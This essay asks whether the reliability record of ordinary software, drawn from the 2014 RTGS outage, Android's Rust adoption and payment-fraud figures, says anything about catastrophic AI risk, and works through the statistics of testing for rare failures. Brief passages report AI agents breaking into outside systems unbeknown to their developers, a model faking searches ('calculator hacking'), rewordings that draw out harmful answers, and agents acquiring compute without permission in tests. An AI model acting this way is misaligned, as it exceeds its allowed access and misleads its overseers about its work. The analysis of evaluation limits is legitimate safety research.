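# Ordinary software reliability as evidence and as a model for catastrophic AI risk

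## The argument from ordinary software to advanced AI

Many people credit software engineering, the discipline of designing, testing, running and repairing computer programs, with making payments, records and online services less prone to loss. Some of them argue that because engineers made ordinary software dependable enough to carry a country's payments, they can also reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. "Advanced AI" means general-purpose systems that act with little supervision and match or exceed human experts in many fields, including systems that companies expect to build but have not built yet. Others think the inference fails. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because they use words such as "reliable" and "safe" differently.

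### Terms, from one payment system

The Bank of England's Real-Time Gross Settlement system (RTGS) moves money between banks and settles large, urgent payments such as house purchases. It settled £133.9 trillion in 2014, according to the consultancy Deloitte's report for the Bank, *Independent review of RTGS outage on 20 October 2014*. On 20 October that year, RTGS stopped for about nine hours after what the Bank had considered a routine change to the membership data for CHAPS, the UK's high-value payment scheme. The outage delayed 142,759 payments worth £289.3 billion, according to Out-Law's *Bank of England to plan 'technical strategy' for RTGS payment system*.

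*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect in a system. An error is a wrong state that the fault produces inside the system, which may or may not reach the people using it. A failure occurs when the system does the wrong thing as a result. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, and active from then on. The RTGS outage shows how long a fault can stay dormant. According to the summary that the Bank of England (2015) published, the root cause was a set of defects introduced by changes to the system's functions in April 2013 and May 2014, so the older defects had been in the software for about eighteen months before the outage.

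Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires, over a stated time and in stated conditions. Krishnan (2003), in the lecture slides *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, writes it as the probability that the system survives the whole interval from 0 to t. Availability is the share of time in which the system is ready to give correct service. A system that drops out for one second in every hour is available 99.97% of the time but never gets through a day without failing. The Bank of England's availability target for RTGS is 99.95%, and it reported 100% for the years 2008 to 2013 in *Independent review of RTGS outage on 20 October 2014 BoE's response*. Even counting every hour of the year, the target allows under four and a half hours of downtime annually, so the nine-hour outage in October 2014 used up about two years' allowance.

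Robustness is how well a system keeps working when conditions differ from those in which its makers tested it. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a capable human can), gives an example in the discussion under his essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* A car might be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but 10% reliable, or 0%, at high speed in cold rain. Robustness against one kind of change is also weak evidence of robustness against another. The payment system RTGS kept running through the financial crisis, about as severe a change in conditions as such a system is likely to face, and then failed after an edit that looked trivial.

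Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm to the world outside the system. A reliable system can be unsafe if its specification is wrong. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a service failure when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. For example, if a fraudster tricks a bank into sending a properly formed instruction, a payment system that promptly settles the correct amount has met its specification even though someone loses money. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, add that safety can be judged only in a particular setting, because the hazards lie in the system's surroundings. They use "safety" for harm that a system does to its environment and "security" for harm that the environment does to the system. AI researchers tend to use "safety" for both.

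### Two kinds of risk

Financial and informational risk is the expected loss of money and of the secrecy, correctness or availability of data. The expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The RTGS outage was almost entirely a loss of availability, because the Bank restored the system before the close of business and all submitted payments cleared, as Central Banking noted in *Investigation unearths flaws in BoE's RTGS system*.

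Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control, from which recovery is partial or impossible. Aviation engineers use "catastrophic" for failures that endanger a single aircraft, a much lower threshold. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, used the word in the larger sense when he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" that could leave most people dead. Raj's article *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports this warning and quotes Christiano's judgement that the AI industry is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

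Tail risk, the part of total risk that comes from rare, very large losses, connects the two kinds. Imagine a payment company that loses £1,000 a thousand times a year and also has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing £10 billion. The small losses cost £1 million a year in expectation, and the rare one costs £10 million. If the company's engineers eliminate every small loss, its accounts will look much better, but total risk will have fallen by only about 9%. Ten years of those accounts would probably not include the large loss, since the chance of avoiding it for a decade is 99%. Catastrophic risk from AI is nearly all tail risk, so a record of small losses can improve a great deal without providing evidence about it.

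### Evidence and model

People who cite the software record often conflate two claims. The first is a forecast, that the record is evidence that catastrophic risk from AI will fall. The second is that software practice is a model, meaning that the methods that produced the record would lower the risk from AI if developers applied them. This second claim is advice, and it can be good advice even if nobody follows it.

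The reliability record of ordinary software could be evidence about AI risk even if the practices behind it are not a model for AI developers. Suppose losses fell mostly because banks pay for their own outages, lose customers and face questions from regulators, and engineers under that pressure kept looking until they found methods that worked. The same pressure on AI companies might lead to quite different methods. That would be a reason to expect AI to become safer, even if copying a payments team's code reviews and test suites would achieve nothing.

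Reliability methods might also work for advanced AI but go unused. Byrnes believes that existing AI companies lack the capability, culture and time for rigorous high-reliability engineering, and mostly don't want to do it. If he is right, we can't predict how these companies will do from the success of other engineers, even if the same methods would work for AI when properly applied. The RTGS outage is a small example of a safeguard that was available but not used. Swift, the financial messaging network, had put a backup service in place at the end of 2013, but the Bank decided not to switch to it during the outage, as Finextra reported in *BofE rapped over crisis management failings in RTGS breakdown*.

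Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging evidence about a single system by how much it adds to prior belief and whether it would support the opposite conclusion equally well. The same test is useful for the evidence claim. A record E supports a hypothesis H only if P(E | H) is greater than P(E | not H). Let E be the clean run of RTGS from 2008 to 2013 and H the hypothesis that catastrophic risk from AI will fall. British payments would have settled on time in 2010 whether or not anyone can control a far more capable AI system decades later, so taken alone the two probabilities are about equal and the record doesn't support H. The probabilities differ only if some mechanism that made software improve is also at work on AI, so anyone who wants to use the record as evidence has to name that mechanism.

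### The argument in premises

The usual candidate is the repair cycle, the sequence in which engineers release a system, observe a failure, find the fault, correct it and release again. With that in place the argument runs:

1. Ordinary engineering reduced financial and informational losses.
2. It did so through the repair cycle, which needs four conditions: failures frequent enough to count, a known right behaviour, failures that people notice and survive, and safeguards that do not fail together.
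3. Advanced AI meets those conditions.
4. So engineers can reduce its catastrophic risk in the same way.

RTGS meets most of the conditions. The right behaviour is clear, since a payment should reach the right account, once, in the right amount and on time, and this made it possible to count the late payments exactly. The failure was impossible to miss, and everyone survived it. The repair cycle also worked, as Deloitte traced the defects and found that testing had not kept pace with the system's growing complexity, and the Bank accepted all of the recommendations. The backup came from a separate organisation, which gave some reason to hope that it would not fail along with the main system. RTGS fits the frequency condition badly, because after six years at 100% availability there were hardly any failures to count. Statistics on failures have to come from less dependable systems, or from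 many systems taken together.

Premise 2 is more open to challenge than it looks. Avižienis and colleagues list four ways to make a system dependable: engineers can prevent faults, tolerate them, remove them, or forecast how many remain and what they will do. Repair after a failure in use is one form of removal. Prevention does not require a failure first, so if it accounts for most of the reliability of ordinary software, the four conditions matter less than the argument supposes. A defender of the argument could claim this, but would then have to explain how prevention works for AI.

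Premise 3 has to mean something different for each of the two claims. For the record to serve as evidence, AI development must meet the conditions now and continue to meet them as systems grow more capable. For software practice to serve only as a model, developers just need to be able to create those conditions. Evidence that companies are racing one another and skipping steps counts heavily against the first reading but barely affects the second. A proof that nobody can specify the right behaviour of an advanced system would undermine both.

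There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. Premise 2 presents the four conditions as necessary, so the repair cycle does not carry over if AI fails one of them, but meeting all four would not guarantee success. The word "reduce" also leaves the amount unspecified. A bank that cuts its outage losses by 90% has done very well, but cutting the chance of human extinction from 10% to 1% would leave a risk that few people would accept from any other technology.

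### Who stands where

Joshua Achiam has made the best-known case for borrowing from engineering. He was OpenAI's head of mission alignment and later its chief futurist, and *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) lists him among the people who have left the company's safety and alignment teams. In 2021 Twitter posts quoted by Byrnes, Achiam said that adopting the safety practices common in other professional engineering fields would be enough to "get there", and he called their wholesale rejection one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people had made. A year later he asked for a detailed written specification of how AI should behave. Achiam is using engineering as a model of what would work, and he counts himself among those who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously.

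Byrnes answers that the practices do not currently apply to AGI, chiefly because nobody can write down what such a system should be doing and because safe tests cannot reproduce the world in which it will act. The two men disagree less than the tone of their exchange implies. Byrnes also regards the practices as the bare minimum for getting a new system right on the first attempt, and he hopes somebody will find a way to apply them to AGI, but he disputes that anyone already knows how.

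Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent their careers on assurance for systems such as aircraft flight control, take a middle position. They think AI developers can learn a good deal from the methods used for critical systems, but that everyday methods do not scale up to critical use, however hard people try. By this distinction, most of the reliability record people cite for payments and online services comes from everyday methods.

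The strongest statement on the optimistic side comes from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the post *Red-teaming existential risk from AI*, who argued that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to treat neural networks (the trained systems behind current AI) differently from every other system. The commenter had worked on a programme to buy up loose anti-aircraft missiles in Libya, and saw a direct causal link between such weapons and deaths but only a tenuous one between software and deaths. The commenter agreed that makers of autopilots and self-driving cars should attend to safety, but saw nothing novel in that.

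This argument has some force against people who call AI different without saying how, but it is weaker than it sounds because engineers do not treat "every other system" the same way. They already build flight controls by different methods from web shops, so classing AI as software does not settle which methods to use. Premise 3 is also a positive claim, so whoever relies on it has to support it. The post makes a related argument from history, that the base rate of human extinction is zero. One reply in the thread points out that nobody could ever have observed any other rate. The clean years of RTGS have the same problem as evidence about AI.

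The comment also predates the incidents of 2026, in which, Raj reports, OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems without the company's researchers knowing. That is a different kind of failure from that of RTGS, which stopped working. The difference only partly meets the burden, because the harm was intrusion, a familiar informational loss.

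## How far ordinary engineering has reduced financial and informational losses

The argument starts from the premise that ordinary engineering has reduced losses of money and data. The figures support this for particular kinds of loss and for losses per pound or euro spent, but total losses have mostly stayed level or risen.

### How everyday practices cut losses

In code review, a second engineer reads a change before it goes into the program and looks for mistakes the author missed. Automated tests are small programs that run the software on prepared inputs and compare the results with known correct answers. Engineers run them after every change, so if a new discount feature breaks the tax calculation, they usually find out within minutes.

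A staged release limits the damage from faults that earlier checks miss. A small share of users get the new version first, while engineers watch for errors. If they see any, they roll back to the old version. If a fault spoils one payment in a thousand at a company that handles ten million payments a day, a full release would spoil 10,000 payments on the first day, but a release to 1% of customers would spoil about 100.

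Databases also protect money by grouping changes into transactions, which are made either completely or not at all. Moving £50 between accounts takes a subtraction and an addition, and if the power fails between the two, the database undoes the subtraction so that the money doesn't vanish. Reconciliation compares two separate records of the same payments, such as a bank's ledger and the card scheme's, and staff investigate any mismatch. Because staff are checking the money rather than the code, they can catch errors whose cause nobody had thought of.

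Memory-safe languages prevent most faults of one kind. A program written in C or C++ can mistakenly read or write outside the memory it is meant to use, and attackers can exploit this to steal data or take over the device. In Rust, a newer language, the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects most code that could cause this error. Further checks stop the program if such an error occurs while it is running.

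### Vulnerabilities in Android

The effect of memory-safe languages is unusually well measured, because Google has counted vulnerabilities in its Android phone software for years. Memory-safety faults fell from 76% of the total to 24% over six years, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20% in 2025, against an industry norm of about 70%. The count covers changes to the Android platform by Google and by outside open-source developers, in all the main languages. Vander Stoep published before the year ended, but considers the figure close to final because Android allows 90 days for patches.

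A share can fall just because other faults become more common, so the absolute count matters too. The Tech Tribune reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024. If the shares and the counts cover the same set of vulnerabilities, the total fell from about 293 to at most 208, and the number of other faults may have doubled. Even so, the kind of fault that Google's engineers were trying to remove became much less common.

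Google reduced its memory safety vulnerabilities without rewriting the old code. Its paper *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that using safe languages for new code quickly lowers the risk of the whole codebase. Engineers gradually find and fix the vulnerabilities in old code, so the total falls if new code adds none. If, for illustration, half of the remaining vulnerabilities disappeared every two and a half years, a quarter would be left after five years without new ones, roughly matching the fall that Google recorded.

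Vander Stoep also estimates that Rust code has over a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than Android's C and C++ code. The estimate compares a single vulnerability, which Google's engineers fixed before release, in about five million lines of Rust with a historical density of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The gap is so wide that the small sample hardly matters. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a steady rate, a 95% confidence interval around one event runs up to about 5.6, and 5.6 in five million lines would still be a density nearly 900 times lower than that of the C and C++. The age of the code is a bigger problem for the comparison, since attackers and researchers have had much longer to search the C and C++.

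Rust seems to reduce ordinary mistakes as well. Engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers. The comparison is fair, but teams choose the language for each job and may have left the most awkward jobs in C++.

This success came more from prevention than from the repair cycle, but engineers learned from a long history of failures which class of fault was worth creating a new language to prevent. Anyone who hopes to prevent AI failures in the same way would need to know which class of fault to rule out, and would have to learn this from something other than catastrophes.

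Google's figures count vulnerabilities that attackers might exploit, and nobody has converted them into money saved or data kept secret. Payment fraud is a better test of the premise because the industry measures losses in pounds and euros.

### Payment fraud

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, shows the annual ratio of card fraud to card turnover falling from 0.084 in 2016 to 0.057 in 2025. The table gives no unit, but the losses make sense only if the ratio is a percentage. If so, criminals took about 8.4p of every £100 spent on cards in 2016 and 5.7p in 2025, a reduction of about a third.

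The clearest technical success in these figures is the fall in counterfeit card losses, from £36.9 million to £4.7 million a year in the same period. UK Finance attributes the long decline to chips in cards, which are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes. It also credits one-time passcodes and stronger identity checks with reducing the average loss per case of card fraud from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025.

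Total card losses fell only slightly, however, from £618.1 million in 2016 to £594.9 million in 2025, and the number of cases doubled to 3.8 million. Criminals also turned to tricking customers into sending the money themselves. Losses from these authorised payments rose from £420.7 million in 2020 to £576.4 million in 2025. Software helps against some of these scams. If a fraudster poses as the victim's solicitor and supplies new account details, the bank can warn that the name and the account don't match. Scams of this type, in which the victim means to pay someone genuine, have shrunk from over half of authorised losses to under a quarter. A name check doesn't help a victim who intends to pay the person running a fake investment scheme, and losses from this and similar scams rose 35% in 2025.

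According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), fraud took about 0.002% of the value of all payments in the European Economic Area each year from 2022 to 2024, or two cents in every €1,000. The total value of fraud rose 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion. The two institutions warn that three years are too few to establish a trend, but the data show no sign that the rate is falling.

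European payment data provide some evidence about one safeguard, strong customer authentication. For many electronic payments, European law requires payers to prove who they are in two independent ways, such as with a password and a registered phone. In 2024 the fraud rate on cards was about 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the rule may not apply, than for domestic payments. Part of that gap probably comes from other differences between foreign and domestic sellers. For bank transfers, there was more fraud on authenticated payments than on unauthenticated ones. The EBA and ECB think this is because banks ask for authentication when a payment is large or looks risky. Authentication probably reduces fraud, but we can't determine by how much from these raw comparisons.

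The EBA (2025) judged strong authentication effective against the main types of fraud when the law took effect, but said that newer types were growing. Manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. Fraud is harder for engineers to prevent than accidents because criminals who are blocked from using one method look for another.

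### Totals and outages

Victims of internet crime reported almost $20.9 billion in losses to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in 2025, up 26% from 2024 and up from $4.2 billion in 2020, according to CyberScoop. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that $17.7 billion of this, about 85%, was lost to fraud, so most of the losses probably came from deception rather than broken software.

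The FBI's total covers only reported losses. Complaints rose 17% in 2025 to just over a million, and greater awareness of the centre could account for some of the increase. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, accounts for only $32.3 million, but the FBI says victims often leave out downtime and repair costs, according to Security Point Break (2026). The total is also not adjusted for growth in online spending. It is therefore weak evidence against the claim that each transaction has become safer, but strong evidence against any claim that Americans as a whole now lose less.

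Losses of availability are harder to track. In 2025 the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs that scrutinises financial policy, obtained outage data from nine large banks and building societies. They had 158 incidents between January 2023 and February 2025, lasting at least 803 hours in total, according to the BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages*. That is about 89 hours per institution. If every incident had stopped the whole bank, average availability would have been about 99.5%. The Bank of England's target for its settlement system allows a tenth as much downtime. Many incidents will have affected only part of a service, so 99.5% is too low, but the count omits two large outages at Barclays and Lloyds.

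We can't tell from these figures whether banks are getting better or worse, because there is no earlier count on the same basis. The two most common causes were problems at outside suppliers and planned changes to systems, according to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. Staged release is meant to make planned changes safe, so the banks either skipped it in some cases or found that it wasn't enough. In March 2026, a faulty overnight update at Lloyds may have exposed the data of up to 447,936 customers (TechRadar, *Lloyds admits nearly half a million banking customers affected by account glitch*, 2026).

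### How the rate can fall while losses rise

From 2016 to 2025, British card fraud losses per pound spent fell by about 32%, but the same figures imply that card spending rose by about 42%. Total losses therefore fell by only about 3% (0.68 × 1.42 ≈ 0.97). Some of the growth in spending may have resulted from the lower fraud rate, since people use cards more when they trust them.

Instant bank transfers in the euro area became safer by one measure of fraud and more dangerous by another. Over three years, the value of these transfers grew by 74% and the value of fraud on them by 59%, so fraud per euro transferred fell by about 9%. But the number of transfers grew by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%, so the share of transfers that were fraudulent rose by about 39%. Both calculations use EBA and ECB data, some of which the reporting firms still have to correct.

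The worst possible loss can rise even if total expected loss falls. Suppose ten shops each run their own payment system and take £10 million a day. Each system fails on two days a year, and the shop loses that day's takings, so together they expect to lose £200 million a year. If they all move to a shared system that fails on only one day a year, expected losses halve to £100 million, but they lose all of it in a single day, whereas each failure used to cost £10 million. Averages don't show this kind of change, and neither the fraud rates nor the FBI's totals measure the largest possible loss.

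The first premise therefore holds, but more narrowly than people usually state it. Engineers have greatly reduced some well-understood kinds of loss and have kept others from growing as fast as the activity that produces them.

### What the record is evidence for

This record is good evidence that memory-safety faults in Android will continue to become rarer, and fairly good evidence that banks will reduce any technical fraud that costs them money often enough. It is relevant to advanced AI only if the same cause applies there, such as companies working harder to prevent failures that cost them money.

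European data give some support to the idea that banks try harder to prevent fraud when they bear the losses. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, but 38% of the losses from card fraud. Transfer fraud rose 24% that year and card fraud rose 4%, although the two kinds of payment differ in many other ways. British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud since late 2024, and in the first year they refunded 88% of the losses the rules cover. Yet losses from authorised fraud rose 19% in 2025. Some of those scams must have begun before the rules did, since victims of fake investments can take years to realise what has happened, but making a bank pay for a loss clearly doesn't guarantee that it can prevent it.

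A small calculation shows how much the record should change anyone's mind about AI. All of its numbers are invented. Let D be the hypothesis that advanced AI carries a large catastrophic risk which ordinary engineering would not remove, and suppose someone gives D a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Let E be the good record of ordinary software. If D is false, engineering is perhaps a little more powerful in general, so take P(E | not D) = 0.95 and P(E | D) = 0.90. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these two numbers, the likelihood ratio:

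Posterior odds of D = (0.20 / 0.80) × (0.90 / 0.95) ≈ 0.237

This corresponds to a probability of about 19.1%. The record is impressive, but it has changed the estimate by less than one percentage point.

More software of the same kind adds little evidence about AI. Payment systems, for example, share methods, suppliers and engineers, so once we know that payment software in general has gone well, one more reliable system adds almost nothing. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the odds by 0.947 for each of a hundred such systems, which would cut the probability of D to about 0.1%.

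Someone who wants a larger update has to defend a lower value for P(E | D) by explaining why the good record of banks and phones would have been surprising if AI were dangerous, and that explanation can't come from the loss statistics.

### The survivorship objection

Some people extend the argument from software to technology in general. They argue that critics feared electricity, aircraft and nuclear power, but society learned to manage all of them, so it will probably manage AI.

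The survivorship objection applies the point about the base rate of extinction to lists like this one, which only survivors can write. Imagine a thousand planets that each develop ten technologies, every one with a 10% chance of wiping out the inhabitants. About 349 planets survive all ten. Their historians will find ten feared technologies and no extinctions, and may conclude that the eleventh is safe, even though it has the same 10% chance of killing them.

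The record is still some evidence, despite this strong objection. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and finds himself alive after the volley. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, if each technology carried a risk of only 0.1%, about 990 of the thousand planets would survive instead of 349. Survival is nearly three times as likely at the lower risk, so it is evidence for that risk. Philosophers disagree about whether observers may use their own survival as evidence in this way. The inference from smaller disasters is less disputed. A technology that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it, so the absence of such disasters is evidence that past technologies were less dangerous. It is weaker evidence about a technology that might do all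 its damage at once.

The best reply to the objection is to drop the claim about extinction and argue from how people behaved. Survivors can check whether their societies noticed a danger, spent money to reduce it and changed the rules. A long record of feared technologies proving manageable is some evidence that societies will do so again. Survivorship still biases this record, since societies that respond badly are less likely to be around to study, but it doesn't make the evidence worthless. To use invented numbers again, suppose a good record of responses has a probability of 0.9 if D is false and 0.6 if D is true. Observing such a record then lowers the probability of D from 20% to about 14%, a far bigger change than the software figures alone could justify.

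The payment responses behind that larger update came after losses had begun, which limits how far to trust it. European lawmakers required strong authentication when the frauds it prevents were already common, and British banks had to refund victims of authorised fraud only after it had gone on for years. This record is evidence that governments and companies will respond to AI harms that build up gradually, but much weaker evidence that they will act before a first catastrophe.

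## What testing and use can show about rare failures

The repair cycle can only improve a system that fails often enough for people to notice and count the failures. Fraud and memory-safety faults are that frequent, but even one catastrophic AI failure would be too many. Developers therefore have to judge the risk of catastrophe from records that contain no such failure, and we can calculate how much evidence a clean record provides.

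### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a system fails on any single run with probability p, and the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances in another. The system gets through one run with probability 1 − p and through n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

P(at least one failure in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000.

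Engineers can also use the formula in reverse. After n runs without a failure, they can ask how high p could be before such a clean record became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and:

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate may be zero. A record of n trials without a failure can't distinguish a rate of zero from any rate much below 3/n.

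The same rule applies to time. RTGS had run for six years without an outage, which gives an upper bound of 3/6 outages per year, or one every two years, so its record was not strong evidence against an outage in 2014.

### Test time for life-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test software on which lives depend. They used the kind of requirement that applies to flight controls, a failure probability of 10^-9 (one in a billion) over a ten-hour mission. That is one failure in about 10^10 hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it. Running ten copies at once would shorten the wait to 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years. A good estimate would take longer still, because it requires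 far more than one failure. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

In practice, developers fix each fault as it appears during testing. A reliability growth model uses the record of past failures to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. If the trend is regular, the model might predict rates too low to measure directly.

Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. One of them, A1, failed on 98% of inputs at the first recorded stage of debugging and on 0.08% at the sixth. On average, each repair cut the failure rate by about three-quarters. A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them in ten hours, so the requirement comes to about 2.8 × 10^-15 failures per input. If the trend continued, A1 would meet that requirement once engineers had removed 23 faults. But they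 can't remove the 23rd until it causes a failure, which would happen about once in 10^14 inputs, or about every 340,000 years. The last fault in the other five programs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. All six estimates assume that the trend holds far beyond the data.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that debugging has diminishing returns. Engineers tend to find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults are harder to find and individually matter less. In one command and control system, total test time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also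 introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the software for a long time again.

Butler and Finelli rejected relying on separately written versions of a program to check one another, because no feasible test could show that the versions fail independently. They did allow that testing could work for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a day has far fewer chances to fail in service. If each test takes a tenth of a second, showing that the system meets the same requirement takes about 16 months instead of a million years, and at one input a month it takes 16 days. Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems usually need longer to process each input, and that testers also have to check whether each answer is right. The testing time therefore depends on how quickly tests can be run and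 checked compared with how often the system is used. An AI system that made one important decision a month would be much easier to test than one that millions of people use every day, provided that testers could produce realistic decisions and recognise a bad one.

### Adding other kinds of evidence

Besides test results, engineers can rely on the track record of their methods, similar products that have worked well, and mathematical proofs about the design. Littlewood and Strigini examined whether this other evidence could make up for the missing years of testing.

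Suppose a development method has produced an extremely reliable system in all n past projects, and that we started with no opinion about the method. The probability that the next project also succeeds is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, this is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the new system falls short. Now suppose the new system runs for 1,000 hours of testing without a failure. If a system that falls short fails, say, once in 100,000 hours on average, it would have a 99% chance of passing this test. Passing therefore lowers the probability that the new system falls short only from 8.33% to 8.26%. Proofs of correctness help, but they apply to a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

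Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one part of it, but not nearly enough for the strictest requirements. They did not claim that such reliability is impossible. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. That record came from counting failures across many copies in service, and nobody could have established the switches' reliability before they were used. When a failure would be catastrophic, reliability has to be established before use.

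Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They reported that cheap computing had eased the limit on test time, because engineers could now simulate very long tests. The doubt had shifted to whether the simulated setting is realistic and whether the "oracle", the procedure that judges each output right or wrong, can be trusted.

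If tests might be unable to detect a flaw, repeating them can reduce the probability of that flaw only so far. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a system has a dangerous flaw, and a separate 5% chance that the test setup would miss the flaw however often it appeared. Even after unlimited clean tests, the probability of a flaw would be (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90), or about 0.55%.

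Littlewood and Strigini also objected to people citing their earlier paper as proof of a fixed numerical limit. How much anyone can show depends on the system, and a nuclear protection system of a few lines is very different from national air traffic control. They now put more weight on the probability that a program is perfect, meaning free of the relevant faults. This could help a defender of the argument from software, because a perfect program doesn't fail however often people run it. If engineers are 99% sure that a program is perfect, they can put the chance that it ever fails at 1% at most, without a million years of testing.

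This case seems hard to make for current language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. These models choose each word partly at random, so a dangerous answer can be unlikely but still possible.

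### Ten million clean runs of an AI model

If a developer tests a new model on ten million tasks and finds no dangerous behaviour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the chance of dangerous behaviour per run. If customers then use the model a billion times a day, the clean test record is still consistent with up to 300 dangerous failures a day. That volume is realistic. Angell and colleagues point out that people already send language models billions of queries a day.

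This hardly matters for a minor harm. If there really were 300 failures a day, users would report some of them within hours and the developer would begin the ordinary repair cycle. But suppose the failure would be a catastrophe, and the developer wants the chance of even one over the next ten years to be at most 1%. The expected number of failures must then be at most about 0.01. A clean test rules out a higher number only if it contains 300 times as many runs as customers will make in that time, which is equivalent to 3,000 years of use.

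Real tests usually support weaker bounds than the rule suggests, because the runs aren't independent. Test writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur (2026) applies a standard correction for this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. With 25 versions of each request and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the results, a test is equivalent to one with about 29% as many independent runs. Ten million runs would then count as about 2.9 million, and the bound would rise from 300 failures a day to about 1,000. Kaur describes the correction as approximate, but any positive correlation raises the bound.

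Safety tests can detect common failures. If a model misbehaves on 1% of requests, 299 independent prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. If it misbehaves on one request in 100,000, testers need almost 300,000 prompts for the same assurance, and the largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed had 2,100. One widely used set has 520 prompts, and a test of that size would more often than not miss a failure rate of one in 1,000. Common AI failures therefore meet the frequency condition, and developers can reduce them much as banks reduce card fraud.

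### Why the bound lapses

Even the bound of 300 failures a day applies only to the model, users and circumstances that the test sampled. Similarly, most of RTGS's years without an outage came before the changes that led to one.

AI developers change their systems far more. OpenAI ran four successive models of its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.1 introduced a new kind of misbehaviour that researchers call "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A clean record for the previous model would have put no bound on how often this happened. Strictly, the count of runs restarts at zero with each new model, unless someone can justify carrying over evidence from the old one.

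Users can also invalidate the bound by wording requests differently, even if the model doesn't change. Angell and colleagues had another AI system reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model. When they asked Phi-4, a small model, how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer at about 5 in a trillion. When they asked for ways to "belittle" someone based on their gender, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000, some 300 million times higher. This was the worst of 25 rewordings, but a large public will try many more. Kaur points out more generally that if failures occur mainly in situations a test hardly ever samples, a test with no failures places no limit on how often they will happen in use.

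The number of opportunities also matters, and its effect can depend heavily on the details of the task. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied tests that break a dangerous task, such as acquiring computing resources without permission, into steps. Testers start the AI agent at each step and see whether it can complete it. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tests at each one. The researchers calculated how many attempts at individual steps the agent could make while its chance of completing the whole task stayed at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

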